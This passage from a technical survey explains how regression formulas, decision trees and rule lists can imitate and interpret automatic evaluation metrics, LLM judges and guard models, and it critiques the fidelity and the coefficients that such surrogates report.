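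| Metric | Meaning | Syntax | Word overlap | Morphology | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

In the linear model of BERTScore's scores, the coefficient for word overlap is more than twice the coefficient for meaning, even though researchers introduced BERTScore partly to avoid BLEU's dependence on exact words. For BLEURT, the coefficient for meaning is larger. Both coefficients are positive for all nine metrics in the comparison.

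Kaster and colleagues checked the result by editing sentences. They paired each of a set of headlines, such as "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", with a professional translator's paraphrase in different words and with a version of the headline with its nouns shuffled ("on dive lobster"). Across 1,452 such cases, the metrics clearly scored the shuffled versions higher than the paraphrases. In a second set of 100 cases, where even the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, the metrics scored the paraphrases higher on average. This tendency was weaker in BERTScore and MoverScore than in two metrics with smaller coefficients for overlap, as the regression would predict. The shuffled sentences don't isolate overlap completely, since a metric that ignores word order would also rate them highly.

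The coefficients were also useful for choosing which metrics to combine. Averaging BERTScore with mSBERT, a metric that depends more on meaning, improved the correlation with human ratings by 8% over the best single metric. Combining metrics with similar coefficients helped less and often lowered the correlation.

The formula worked much less well for metrics that compare a translation directly with its source. On Chinese–English translations, R² was only 0.30 to 0.39. Kaster and colleagues suspected that the embeddings of the two languages are poorly aligned, so that even perfect translations of some sentences get low scores. They added a cross-lingual factor, which is the score the metric gives the source sentence paired with its Google translation. This raised R² from 0.39 to 0.68 for XMoverScore, the cross-lingual version of MoverScore. The other four metrics gained between 0.07 and 0.13,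 probably because their developers had trained them on pairs of translated sentences.

The added factor is itself an output of the black box. It shows that much of the variation in XMoverScore's scores depends on the source sentence, but not why some sentences score lower than others.

### Judges that grade the criteria first

Many LLM judges score a text on several criteria before they give a verdict, so a regression can use those scores as its factors without collecting more data. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) define *schematic adherence* as the share of variation in the verdict that the judge's own criterion scores explain. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then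 gave an overall verdict, all on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

With fᵢⱼ as the score on criterion j in comparison i and oᵢ as the verdict, they fitted two formulas:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfᵢⱼ + εᵢ

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfᵢⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼⱼfᵢⱼ² + Σ_{j<l} βⱼₗfᵢⱼfᵢₗ + εᵢ

The longer formula adds the square of each of the five criteria and the product of each of their ten pairs. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two formulas' R² values. When both formulas use the same data, this is always the longer formula's R², because the longer formula contains the shorter one.

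| Judge | R², linear | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

These judges are now old, but the method also applies to new ones. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubric. A low R² could mean that a judge uses hidden criteria, but it could also come from random variation or a formula of the wrong form.

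The small gain from squares and products suggests that simple curves and interactions aren't the main problem. The prompt also told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. A judge that does this will weigh style differently for a poem and a proof, and no single set of coefficients can reproduce that. Suppose the verdict equals the correctness score on half of the questions and the style score on the other half. If the two scores vary independently and by the same amount, the best formula gives each a weight of 0.5 and gets an R² of only 0.5, even though the criteria completely determine every verdict. Adding squares and products wouldn't help, but using a separate formula for each kind of question would, as would a decision tree that splits first on the kind of question.

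This explanation works only if the criteria differ enough for the weights to matter. In the example, a correlation of r between the two scores gives an R² of (1 + r)/2, so r = 0.93 would give an R² of 0.97. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria, and Chehbouni and colleagues note that LLM judges often blur criteria such as fluency and relevance. But an earlier analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgements on the same benchmark, in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), found that only correctness, completeness and style were closely correlated, while safety and conciseness had little connection with them. R² could therefore still fall considerably if a judge gave conciseness more weight on some questions than on others.

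Random variation certainly played some part. When the software couldn't extract a label from a judge's response, it recorded "no preference". This affected 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's labels but 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the setting. If the software extracts only the verdict or only the criterion scores, the two no longer match and R² falls, whatever standards the judge applied. Newer judges rarely have this problem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) obtained a usable verdict from 16,996 of 17,000 calls.

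Running the judge again on the same comparisons would help to separate noise from hidden criteria, because a criterion such as a preference for longer answers would move the verdict in the same direction each time, and noise would not. Without this check, it is premature to treat all unexplained variation as bias, as *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) does when it uses √(1 − R²) to help calibrate the noise added to judges' scores.

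A high R² can also mislead. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, and then declares it better on every criterion, would get an R² of 1 even though the rubric had no influence. Schematic adherence measures whether the verdict is consistent with the criterion scores, and both come from the same response.

When the same regression was run on the final ranking of models instead of single verdicts, R² was 0.998, or 1.000 with squares and products added. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion to a ranking hides the underlying disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of questions also cancels noise. Each set contained only 10 to 12 models, so if the regression used one ranking at a time, a formula with 21 coefficients would fit perfectly whatever the scores were.

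### The reason a model names

An LLM judge can also state the reason for its judgement, and a fitted formula can be used to check that reason. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options described by four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. In one theme, the options were drugs described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one with the better five-year patient outcome. The other themes were public policy and software. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model gave its choice and named the single most important attribute.

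For each model and theme, the researchers fitted a logistic formula to 4,800 choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, and d_f is the number of levels by which A is better than B on attribute f, from −2 to 2. Each attribute contributes β_f d_f, and the *driver* is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted option. Suppose the coefficients are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, the contributions are +1.5 and −2.0. With no other differences and β₀ = 0, the probability of choosing A is 38%, so the formula predicts B, and safety is the driver even though efficacy has the larger coefficient.

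On new pairs, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices of four small models, each tested with and without reasoning. Giving all attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on which each option was better predicted 63.4%. The model named the attribute that drove its choice in 61.0% of cases. Asking it in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave about the same result, 61.3%.

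To check both methods, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant control attribute, "packaging symmetry" or "label border thickness", in two versions of the drug theme. The models named these attributes in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and the formula identified them as the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. The models therefore don't name attributes at random, and the formula rarely finds an influence where there is none.

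The shape of the formula also matters little here. A lookup table with an entry for each combination of differences, which can represent any interaction between attributes, predicted 80.6% of choices and identified the same driver in about 93% of cases. The remaining errors probably come mostly from randomness and from how the prompt presents the options, since two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time when the order was changed or the model was run again.

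The practical ceiling for the 61% match rate is about 80%. When the formula predicts the wrong option, the driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible stated reason can hardly match it. But it is also easy to match the driver by luck, since an option is often better on only one or two attributes. If the levels were drawn evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match the driver in about half of all cases. The real models did only somewhat better than this.

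Part of the disagreement comes from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally. In those cases the stated attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one attribute was clearly ahead. Reasoning raised agreement on software choices from 62% to 77% for GPT-5-mini but lowered it from 50% to 43% for Ministral-3-14B, whose choices had also become harder to predict.

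The most direct evidence comes from removing attributes. In 314 cases where the stated and fitted reasons differed, removing the attribute identified by the fit changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. Some choices would have changed anyway because the models are not fully consistent, but this affects both figures.

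This implies that the reasons LLM judges write are likely to mention something relevant but may miss what mattered most. The experiment was also an unusually easy test, because both options were short tables and only the attributes, their order and the labels A and B could influence the choice. A judge that reads two long answers can also respond to their length or tone, and may not mention either.

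### Letting the texts suggest the properties

For ordinary texts, somebody has to decide which properties to measure, and a regression can't show the effect of a property that nobody thought of. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses language models to propose the properties. A model compares many pairs of texts and writes down how the two texts in each pair differ and which is stronger in each respect. A second model call then groups remarks with the same meaning, such as "clear structure" and "well organised", into features.

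Next, a statistical model estimates a score for every text on every feature. If Δ is the difference between two texts' scores on feature k, then

P(the comparison mentions k) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γₖ)

P(it names the text shown first as stronger, given that it mentions k) = σ(Δ + β)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The term log(2 cosh Δ) is a smooth version of the size of the difference, so large differences are more likely to attract a remark. γₖ describes how readily the model comments on feature k, and β describes its preference for the text shown first. When a comparison doesn't mention a feature, this also counts as evidence that the two texts are similar in that respect.

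The researchers tested the pairwise method on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 relevant properties built in, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. The method recovered all 16. When GPT-5.4 was given all the letters at once and asked directly for features, it found 13, and scoring its features several times didn't recover the other three. The pairwise method cost $3.45, compared with $0.26 for the direct request.

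In a second version, designed for auditing judges, the judge picks the better text and lists the qualities on which the winner is ahead. The probability that the first text wins is

P(first text wins) = σ(Σₖ Δₖ + β)

A feature influences the verdicts more when the texts' scores on it vary more. Arnaudo and colleagues applied this approach to four LLM judges from different developers, with 2,000 comparisons of 100 essays in each of two collections. For persuasive essays, control of the thesis had nearly the same influence in all four judges (0.94 to 1.01), but the influence of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. Position strongly affected some judges' verdicts. With the largest value of β, 2.6, the essay in the favoured position would win 93% of comparisons between equally good essays.

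The total scores predicted winners well on held-out comparisons, and their rank correlation with human scores was between 0.77 and 0.92. These results support the totals but provide little evidence about how the method divides them among features. Each essay's feature scores are free parameters, and only their sum enters the formula for the winner, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one score per essay could achieve the same results.

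How the model divides a score among features depends on what the judge mentions. The fitted differences predicted mentions better than a judge's general habits did, but they reduced squared error by only 3% to 23%. The prompt also told judges not to count "length in itself" as a quality. If a judge prefers long essays anyway, those essays will get higher totals, and the model will attribute the increase to other qualities that long essays tend to have. Freedman and Toni found that models often name the wrong attribute, so features built from stated reasons are best treated as hypotheses for further tests.

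### Misleading coefficients

*Correlated factors* make coefficients unstable. If two properties have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.93, the correlation between Feuer and colleagues' criteria, the standard errors are 2.7 times as large. Ridge regression reduces this instability by penalising large coefficients, but the penalty then partly determines how credit is divided between the properties.

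*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) uses ridge regression to relate evaluators' scores to writing style. In its data, neutral tone and joyful tone are almost perfectly negatively correlated, because both are categories of one probability distribution. The paper finds that their coefficients have opposite signs and interprets this as a genuine preference. But ridge regression would tend to produce the same pattern for an evaluator that responds only to joy. If neutrality is exactly the negative of joy, and only joy affects the score, with a true effect of 1, a slight penalty yields coefficients of about 0.5 for joy and −0.5 for neutrality, because these have a smaller sum of squares than 1 and 0. To find out which property matters, researchers need texts in which one changes without the other, such as counterfactual rewrites.

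*Omitted factors* distort the coefficients of measured factors that correlate with them. Suppose an evaluator rewards accuracy with a standardised coefficient of 0.5 and ignores length, but length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6. A regression on length alone then gives length a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This also happened with XMoverScore. When Kaster and colleagues added the cross-lingual factor, the coefficient for meaning fell from 0.37 to 0.18, word overlap fell from 0.40 to 0.18, and syntax rose from −0.08 to 0.10.

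*DSArena* (2026), which studies people's votes between data analyses by AI agents, describes a common problem. Stronger models may win because they reason better, but they also tend to run longer and include more figures, so those features can look more persuasive than they are. The study therefore adds the identity of both models to the regression. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) similarly controls for length. For each feature it discovers, it calculates how much the predicted chance of winning changes when the feature switches from one response to the other while the difference in length stays the same. These adjustments remove only the effects of factors that researchers include, and only in the form they assume, which here is linear for length.

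A regression attributes part of the effect of *badly measured factors* to other factors that correlate with them. For example, a metric might respond only to a translation's true meaning, while the regression uses human ratings of meaning in which half of the variation is error. If word overlap has a correlation of 0.5 with true meaning, the regression gives the ratings a coefficient of 0.61 and overlap 0.29, with an R² of 0.57. Overlap gets a coefficient even though the metric doesn't use it, because it contains information about the true meaning that the ratings missed. These numbers are not far from BLEURT's 0.48, 0.30 and 0.57, so the regression alone can't establish that BLEURT rewards shared words.

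Collecting more texts makes this problem harder to notice. The false coefficient stays near 0.29 while its margin of error shrinks, so it becomes statistically significant. Simulations in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) show that such false positives are most common when samples are large and measurements are moderately reliable, with rates approaching 100% in some cases. Surrogates for automatic evaluators are especially prone to this error because scoring many more texts is easy. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which explicitly include measurement error.

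Changing who measures the properties can also change the result. *JudgeProfile* (2026) explains the verdicts of 19 LLM judges with 87 attributes of the responses. When each judge measured the attributes itself, the average coefficient was 4.29 for a correct final answer and 1.92 for calibration, in units of the average size of a judge's coefficients. When the majority reading of all 19 judges was used to explain the same verdicts, both coefficients were 3.26. A judge's own readings may better reflect the attributes it detected, but its preferred verdict can also bias them.

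*A shift in the texts* can change the coefficients of an evaluator that hasn't changed. Kaster and colleagues repeated their regressions on STS, a collection of simpler English sentence pairs with human similarity ratings:

| Metric | Meaning, WMT | Meaning, STS | Word overlap, WMT | Word overlap, STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
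| mUSE | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

mUSE compares embeddings of whole sentences. Its scores depend more on word overlap in one collection and more on meaning in the other. Differences in the quality of the human ratings may explain part of this. For the metrics that don't use a reference, the researchers replaced the ratings with ones from another dataset, and the coefficients for meaning dropped from as much as 0.47 to between 0.06 and 0.14.

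Standardising contributes to the problem, because it makes coefficients depend on how much each property varies. Suppose an evaluator adds up meaning and word overlap with equal weight. If the two are independent and vary equally, both coefficients are 0.71. If overlap varies half as much, the coefficients become 0.89 for meaning and 0.45 for overlap. Reporting coefficients in the original units as well avoids this confusion, but not the confusion caused by a curved relationship or an omitted factor that changes with the texts.

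A comparison between evaluators is therefore safest when they score identical texts. *Behind Aggregate Scores*, for example, keeps 500 prompts and their responses fixed and changes only the judge model and its instructions. A good fit on one collection doesn't guarantee a good fit on another, so using a formula on a new kind of text requires measuring R² again on that text.

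## Decision trees and rule lists that imitate an evaluator

A linear formula gives each property the same weight for every text. It therefore failed in the previous section to imitate an imaginary judge whose verdict equals the correctness score on half of the questions, say proofs, and the style score on the other half, say poems. A *decision tree* can reproduce this judge exactly. It consists of simple tests, such as "Is this a proof?", and each answer leads either to another test or to a *leaf*, which contains a prediction. A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies gives the prediction.

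### Growing a tree on an evaluator's scores

To fit a tree, a researcher describes each text by a set of features, such as the presence of certain words, properties like length, or answers to questions about the text. A program then tries splitting the texts on every feature and keeps the split that best separates high scores from low ones. For numerical scores, this is usually the split with the smallest sum of squared differences between each score and its group's average. The program repeats the search within each group until it reaches a depth limit or the groups become too small.

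The three-unit evaluator from the section on masking gives a text 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.1c + 0.4bc, where a is a polite opening, b a claim and c its citation. Over its eight variants, the squared distances from the overall average sum to 0.36. These are the options for the first split:

| Split on | Average with the unit | Average without it | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
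| b | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The program chooses c, then splits the four variants that contain the citation on b. The tree has three leaves, predicting 0.25 for texts without the citation, 0.35 for those with the citation but no claim, and 0.75 for those with both. Its R² is 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the equally weighted linear formula, and it shows that the claim and the citation interact.

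The tree leaves out the polite opening, which adds 0.1 to the score of any text that has one. Including it would mean splitting all three leaves on a, which gives six leaves and an R² of 1. A linear formula needs only one coefficient for the same effect. Trees therefore work well when the effect of one feature depends on another, but they need extra leaves to represent effects that add up.

If the evaluator returns verdicts instead of scores, the program must use a different measure of how mixed a group is. *Gini impurity* is 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of each verdict in the group. Suppose a guard model, which is an LLM judge that screens for harmful content, flags 50 of 100 texts, so the impurity is 0.5. A test then splits the texts into a group of 60, with 45 flagged, and a group of 40, with 5 flagged. The impurities of the two groups are 0.375 and 0.219, and their average weighted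 by group size is 0.31, so the split reduces impurity by 0.19. Other programs use entropy, −Σ p log p, and call the reduction *information gain*.

The search is greedy, considering only the next split, so it misses the simplest tree for the judge of proofs and poems, which splits on the kind of question first and has four leaves. If the scores favour each answer equally often, the average verdict is the same for proofs and poems, so splitting on the kind of question first gains nothing. The program starts with correctness or style instead and needs six leaves and an extra level to reproduce the verdicts. All its predictions are right, but the rule is harder to see.

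Researchers measure a tree's fidelity on held-out texts, because a tree with one leaf for every text would reproduce all the scores it was fitted to without explaining any of them.

### Asking for more examples near a split

Trees that imitate neural networks are much older than LLM judges. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented the program TREPAN, which addresses a weakness of ordinary trees. The weakness is that each split divides the examples, so the lower splits depend on very few of them. With 1,000 texts and even splits, only about 31 texts reach a node after five levels. The share of flagged texts in a group that small can have a standard error of 9 percentage points, so chance largely decides which split looks best.

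Anyone imitating a network can always use it to label more examples. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to a node, labels them with the network, and chooses a split only when it has at least 1,000 examples. With that many, the standard error of an estimated proportion is at most 1.6 percentage points. To choose which node to expand next, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each node by the share of those that the tree still classifies differently from the network, and picks the node with the highest product.

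On four tasks, with at most 15 tests per tree, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of held-out examples. They were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a tree fitted directly to the data 71.0%.

TREPAN draws the value of each feature independently, which can produce unrealistic inputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a mixture of normal distributions to the real inputs and sample directly from the part of that distribution that reaches a given node. An older method sampled from all inputs and discarded those that didn't reach the node, so if one input in 1,000 reaches it, 1,000 draws yield about one usable example. Bastani and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, their tree converges to the one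 the greedy search would choose with unlimited data, though that tree may still imitate the black box poorly.

One of their trees imitated a model that predicts diabetes risk from medical records, and it revealed an effect that would be hard to find with importance scores. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the model assigned a lower risk to those who also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who may have advised them on prevention. None of the diagnoses were among the model's 40 most influential features overall, because they mattered only in this subgroup. An LLM judge could similarly reward citations only in medical answers.

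Extra queries are harder to get for texts. If the features are masked words, the explainer can keep the words on the path fixed and mask the others at random. If the features are properties, someone has to write a new text for each combination, and drawing the properties independently would produce impossible combinations, such as a ten-word answer with twelve factual claims.

### A tree in place of LIME's linear formula

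LIME already collects scores for many variants of one text, so a tree can easily replace its linear formula. *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tree and chooses a depth between 2 and 10 by cross-validation. On eight tabular datasets, its average R² on the variants was 0.32 higher than LIME's. The paper also explains two simple classifiers of book reviews. For the one that was itself a decision tree, R² rose from between 0.49 and 0.61 to over 0.99.

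The closer fit didn't always produce better explanations. The researchers measured what share of the classifier's ten most important words the explanations found, counting only words that occurred in the review. For the decision-tree classifier, LIME and a version of Tilia that combines ten runs tied for the best result, 97%, although LIME's R² was 0.53 and Tilia's was 0.999.

One possible reason is that Tilia converts its tree back into importance scores. The usual conversion scores each feature by how much its splits reduce the squared error. In the three-unit example, this gives 0.53 to the citation, 0.47 to the claim and nothing to the polite opening, but the scores no longer show that the citation and the claim interact. The scores also have no sign. Tilia treats them all as positive for the predicted label, so a word that counted against the prediction appears to support it.

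Trees did not make the explanations much more repeatable either. When the researchers reran LIME with new random variants, trees gave more consistent results than the linear formula in 11 of 20 cases, but the average improvement was small.

### Trees for people's and models' preferences

In January 2025, Li published a study for RLHFlow, an open-source project on reward models, that used decision trees to compare how people and language models choose between two responses. The study used 2,448 pairs from HelpSteer2, where people had rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 30 models, now outdated, chose between the two responses in each pair. Li then fitted a separate tree to each model's choices and one to people's choices, using the differences between the two responses' ratings as features. Trees with a depth of 3, which have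 at most eight leaves, did best on a validation set.

The trees for people and for GPT-4o were very similar. Both split on helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split on verbosity first. The pattern held when Li fitted 100 trees per model to resampled data and averaged the importance of each attribute. The models that agreed least with people depended strongly on verbosity and little on helpfulness.

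Helpfulness is an overall rating of quality, so its place at the top of the human tree has limited value as an explanation. People will tend to prefer the response that people rated as more helpful. The tree for GPT-4o likewise shows that its choices follow human ratings of helpfulness, but it doesn't show which features of the text GPT-4o responded to.

The trees also leave out the order of the responses, which had a large effect. Li showed each pair in both orders and kept a choice only if it stayed the same. 13 of the 34 models made the same choice in both orders for fewer than half of the pairs. Li dropped models that did so for less than 20% of pairs, but for any remaining model below 50%, the tree describes only a minority of the model's choices.

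Li also built a reward model whose last step is a decision tree. A network predicts the five ratings for each response, and a tree of depth 3 uses the differences between two responses' ratings to choose the preferred one. The model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, the highest at the time, compared with 94.3 for the reward model it was based on. The tree explains the last step faithfully because it performs that step. But its first splits were at helpfulness differences of about 0.03 points, which is too small for a reader to check against the texts, and it doesn't explain how the network arrives at the ratings.

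### Rules made from important words

HelpSteer2 came with human ratings, but most collections of texts don't. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, take the features from local explanations instead. Their method, GELPE, has five steps:

1. Run a local explainer, such as LIME or SHAP, on many texts.
2. Average each word's scores for each label, and keep the K highest-scoring words per label. (Adding up the scores instead would favour common words, since a weak word that occurs 5,000 times can beat a strong one that occurs ten times.)
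3. Add pairs of these words that occur within five tokens of each other.
4. Describe each text by a list of ones and zeros for the presence or absence of each word and pair, and fit a tree to the model's outputs.
5. Turn each leaf into a rule.

Agiollo and colleagues tested GELPE on text classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. The rules for spam comments on YouTube look for words such as "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe". These are the results for YouTube comments with LIME as the explainer:

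| Words kept per label (K) | Fidelity | Rules | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.0% | 32 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 92.0% | 56 | 9.3 |
| 150 | 94.0% | 57 | 9.4 |
| 200 | 93.2% | 60 | 11.3 |
| 250 | 92.8% | 68 | 13.0 |

Going from 50 to 150 words raises fidelity by six points but nearly doubles the number of rules. Beyond 150 words, the rules get longer and fidelity falls. On a harder task, recognising the moral values expressed in tweets about the 2016 US election, 131 rules with an average of 11 conditions each matched only 77% of BERT's outputs.

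The choice of local explainer can matter more than K. With 50 words per label on YouTube, fidelity was 88% with LIME but 43% with SHAP. *CFIRE* (2025), another method that merges local explanations into global rules, also did much better when it could choose among several explainers. Low fidelity may therefore mean that the explainer picked the wrong words, not that the model is too complicated for rules.

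### "Because" and "despite"

Rules built from words can't express a concept like "the violence is fictional". *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* presents two methods that build rules from concepts. CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE merges these explanations into a global set of rules.

In one example, a guard model wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. CLoVE first has another language model argue for each possible label and condenses the arguments into short concepts. LIME then finds the words that support each label, here "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. A third model call removes any concept that these words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the question is harmful *because* of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", *despite* the "culinary context" and "genuine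 inquiry". The "despite" part is useful because it suggests an exception missing from the guard's instructions.

GloVE builds a network of the concepts from all the explanations and links those that appear on opposite sides of the same explanation. It groups similar concepts, has a language model suggest names for each group, and uses a fact-checking program to choose the name that follows from the most concepts in the group. It then merges the concepts that imply the name with a high enough probability. After several rounds, each remaining concept becomes a rule, such as "harmful if there is a request for a weapon, despite a video game context".

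The paper describes the concepts as causally verified, which overstates what CLoVE does. CLoVE only tests whether a list of words supports a concept, without changing the concept in the text to see whether the guard's verdict changes. The concepts also come from a model other than the guard, and LIME's weaknesses carry over. GloVE's mathematical guarantee is similarly limited because it covers whether merged concepts follow from the original ones, not whether the guard uses them.

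When making predictions, a rule with a "despite" part applies only if at least one of the opposing concepts is present. A request for a weapon with no mitigating context therefore doesn't match the example rule, although it is the clearer case of harm.

The researchers compared GloVE with GELPE on two guard models, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. Each cell below gives the share of matching verdicts, followed by the F1 score for "harmful" verdicts. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of texts that both the guard and the rules label harmful, FP is the number that only the rules label harmful, and FN is the number that only the guard labels harmful.

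| Texts | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.28 |
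| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.08 |

GloVE does better than GELPE for Granite Guardian on every set except BeaverTails, where they tie. For Llama Guard, GELPE matches more verdicts on five of the seven sets, although its F1 score is far lower on two of them.

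Small differences in the table mean little, because the same paper reports GloVE's fidelity again in a second set of results, and the two figures differ by up to 0.09. The OpenAIMod results for Llama Guard are also inconsistent. GloVE's figures imply that the guard flagged at least 42% of the texts, while GELPE's imply at most 39%, so the two methods were probably tested on different samples.

### When a constant answer would do as well

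The highest numbers in the table come from sets such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests. If a guard flags 99% of a set, a surrogate that labels every request harmful has a fidelity of 0.99 but contains no information about the guard.

On these two sets, GELPE imitates Llama Guard with a fidelity of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.99, and it is one point more accurate than the guard at recognising harmful requests. A surrogate that always answered "harmful" would get the same figures if the guard missed 1% of the requests. For Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests, GELPE has a fidelity of 0.22, an F1 score of 0.35 and an accuracy 78 points below the guard's. These figures are only compatible if the guard flagged about 99% of the requests, so always answering "harmful" would have beaten GloVE's 0.95.

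The same problem can occur with harmless texts. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, GELPE matches 63% of Llama Guard's verdicts and GloVE matches 60%. But GELPE's F1 score of 0.08 means that it correctly labelled fewer than 2% of the texts as harmful. Always answering "harmless" would match about 61% of the verdicts, so GELPE's lead over GloVE is not evidence that its rules describe the guard better.

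GELPE's original tests included the SMS dataset, which contains 4,827 legitimate messages and 747 spam messages, so always answering "legitimate" is right 86.6% of the time. BERT's labels were almost all correct, so this constant answer would match them about as often. GELPE with LIME had a fidelity of 86.2% to 86.8%, depending on K. The best explainer reached 91.8%, a modest improvement over always answering "legitimate".

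Fidelity should therefore always be reported alongside the score that the best constant answer would get. Cohen's kappa is an alternative, because it is zero for any constant answer.

A faithful surrogate should make the same mistakes as the guard it imitates, so the robustness result is also easy to misread. When the researchers pasted unrelated text around the OpenAIMod examples, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. The researchers count this in favour of the rules, which may indeed be more robust as a moderation system, but somebody who relied on them to understand the guard would not learn that padding a text can mislead it.

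A user study tested whether the rules help people to anticipate a guard. The researchers divided 18 colleagues into two groups, gave one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's, and asked everyone to predict the verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%. The difference was not significant, though with so few people only a very large one would have been. There was no group without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful, but the researchers concluded that people had struggled to understand them.

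### A tree of questions

The judge itself can also supply a tree's features. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, October 2026) builds a tree from plain-language questions, such as whether a user's situation confirms a condition required by a rule. A judge model answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the program picks the question with the largest information gain at every node.

Unlike the trees above, this one is fitted to the correct labels instead of the judge's verdicts. It uses the judge's answers as features, and its output replaces the judge's final decision. The path through the tree therefore faithfully explains how the answers led to the decision, but each answer still comes from a black box.

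The main test, ShARC, has 8,276 cases in which a system must decide whether a written rule applies to a user. The possible answers are yes, no, irrelevant and "more information needed". JEV, a commercial judge model, was right in 68.23% of cases when asked for the decision directly. A tree fitted to JEV's answers was right in 67.70% and needed about three questions per case, so splitting up the decision lowered accuracy by only 0.53 percentage points.

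When JEV executed a tree that the researchers had fitted to another judge's answers, accuracy was only 47.87%. A new tree, fitted to JEV's answers to an initial set of 12 questions, reached 64.39%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the old tree drew on a different set of 20 questions. But the two judges clearly interpret questions differently. On the same 5,243 cases, they answered one of the questions as follows:

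| Judge | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier judge | 199 | 5,044 | 0 |
| JEV | 2,156 | 1,843 | 1,244 |

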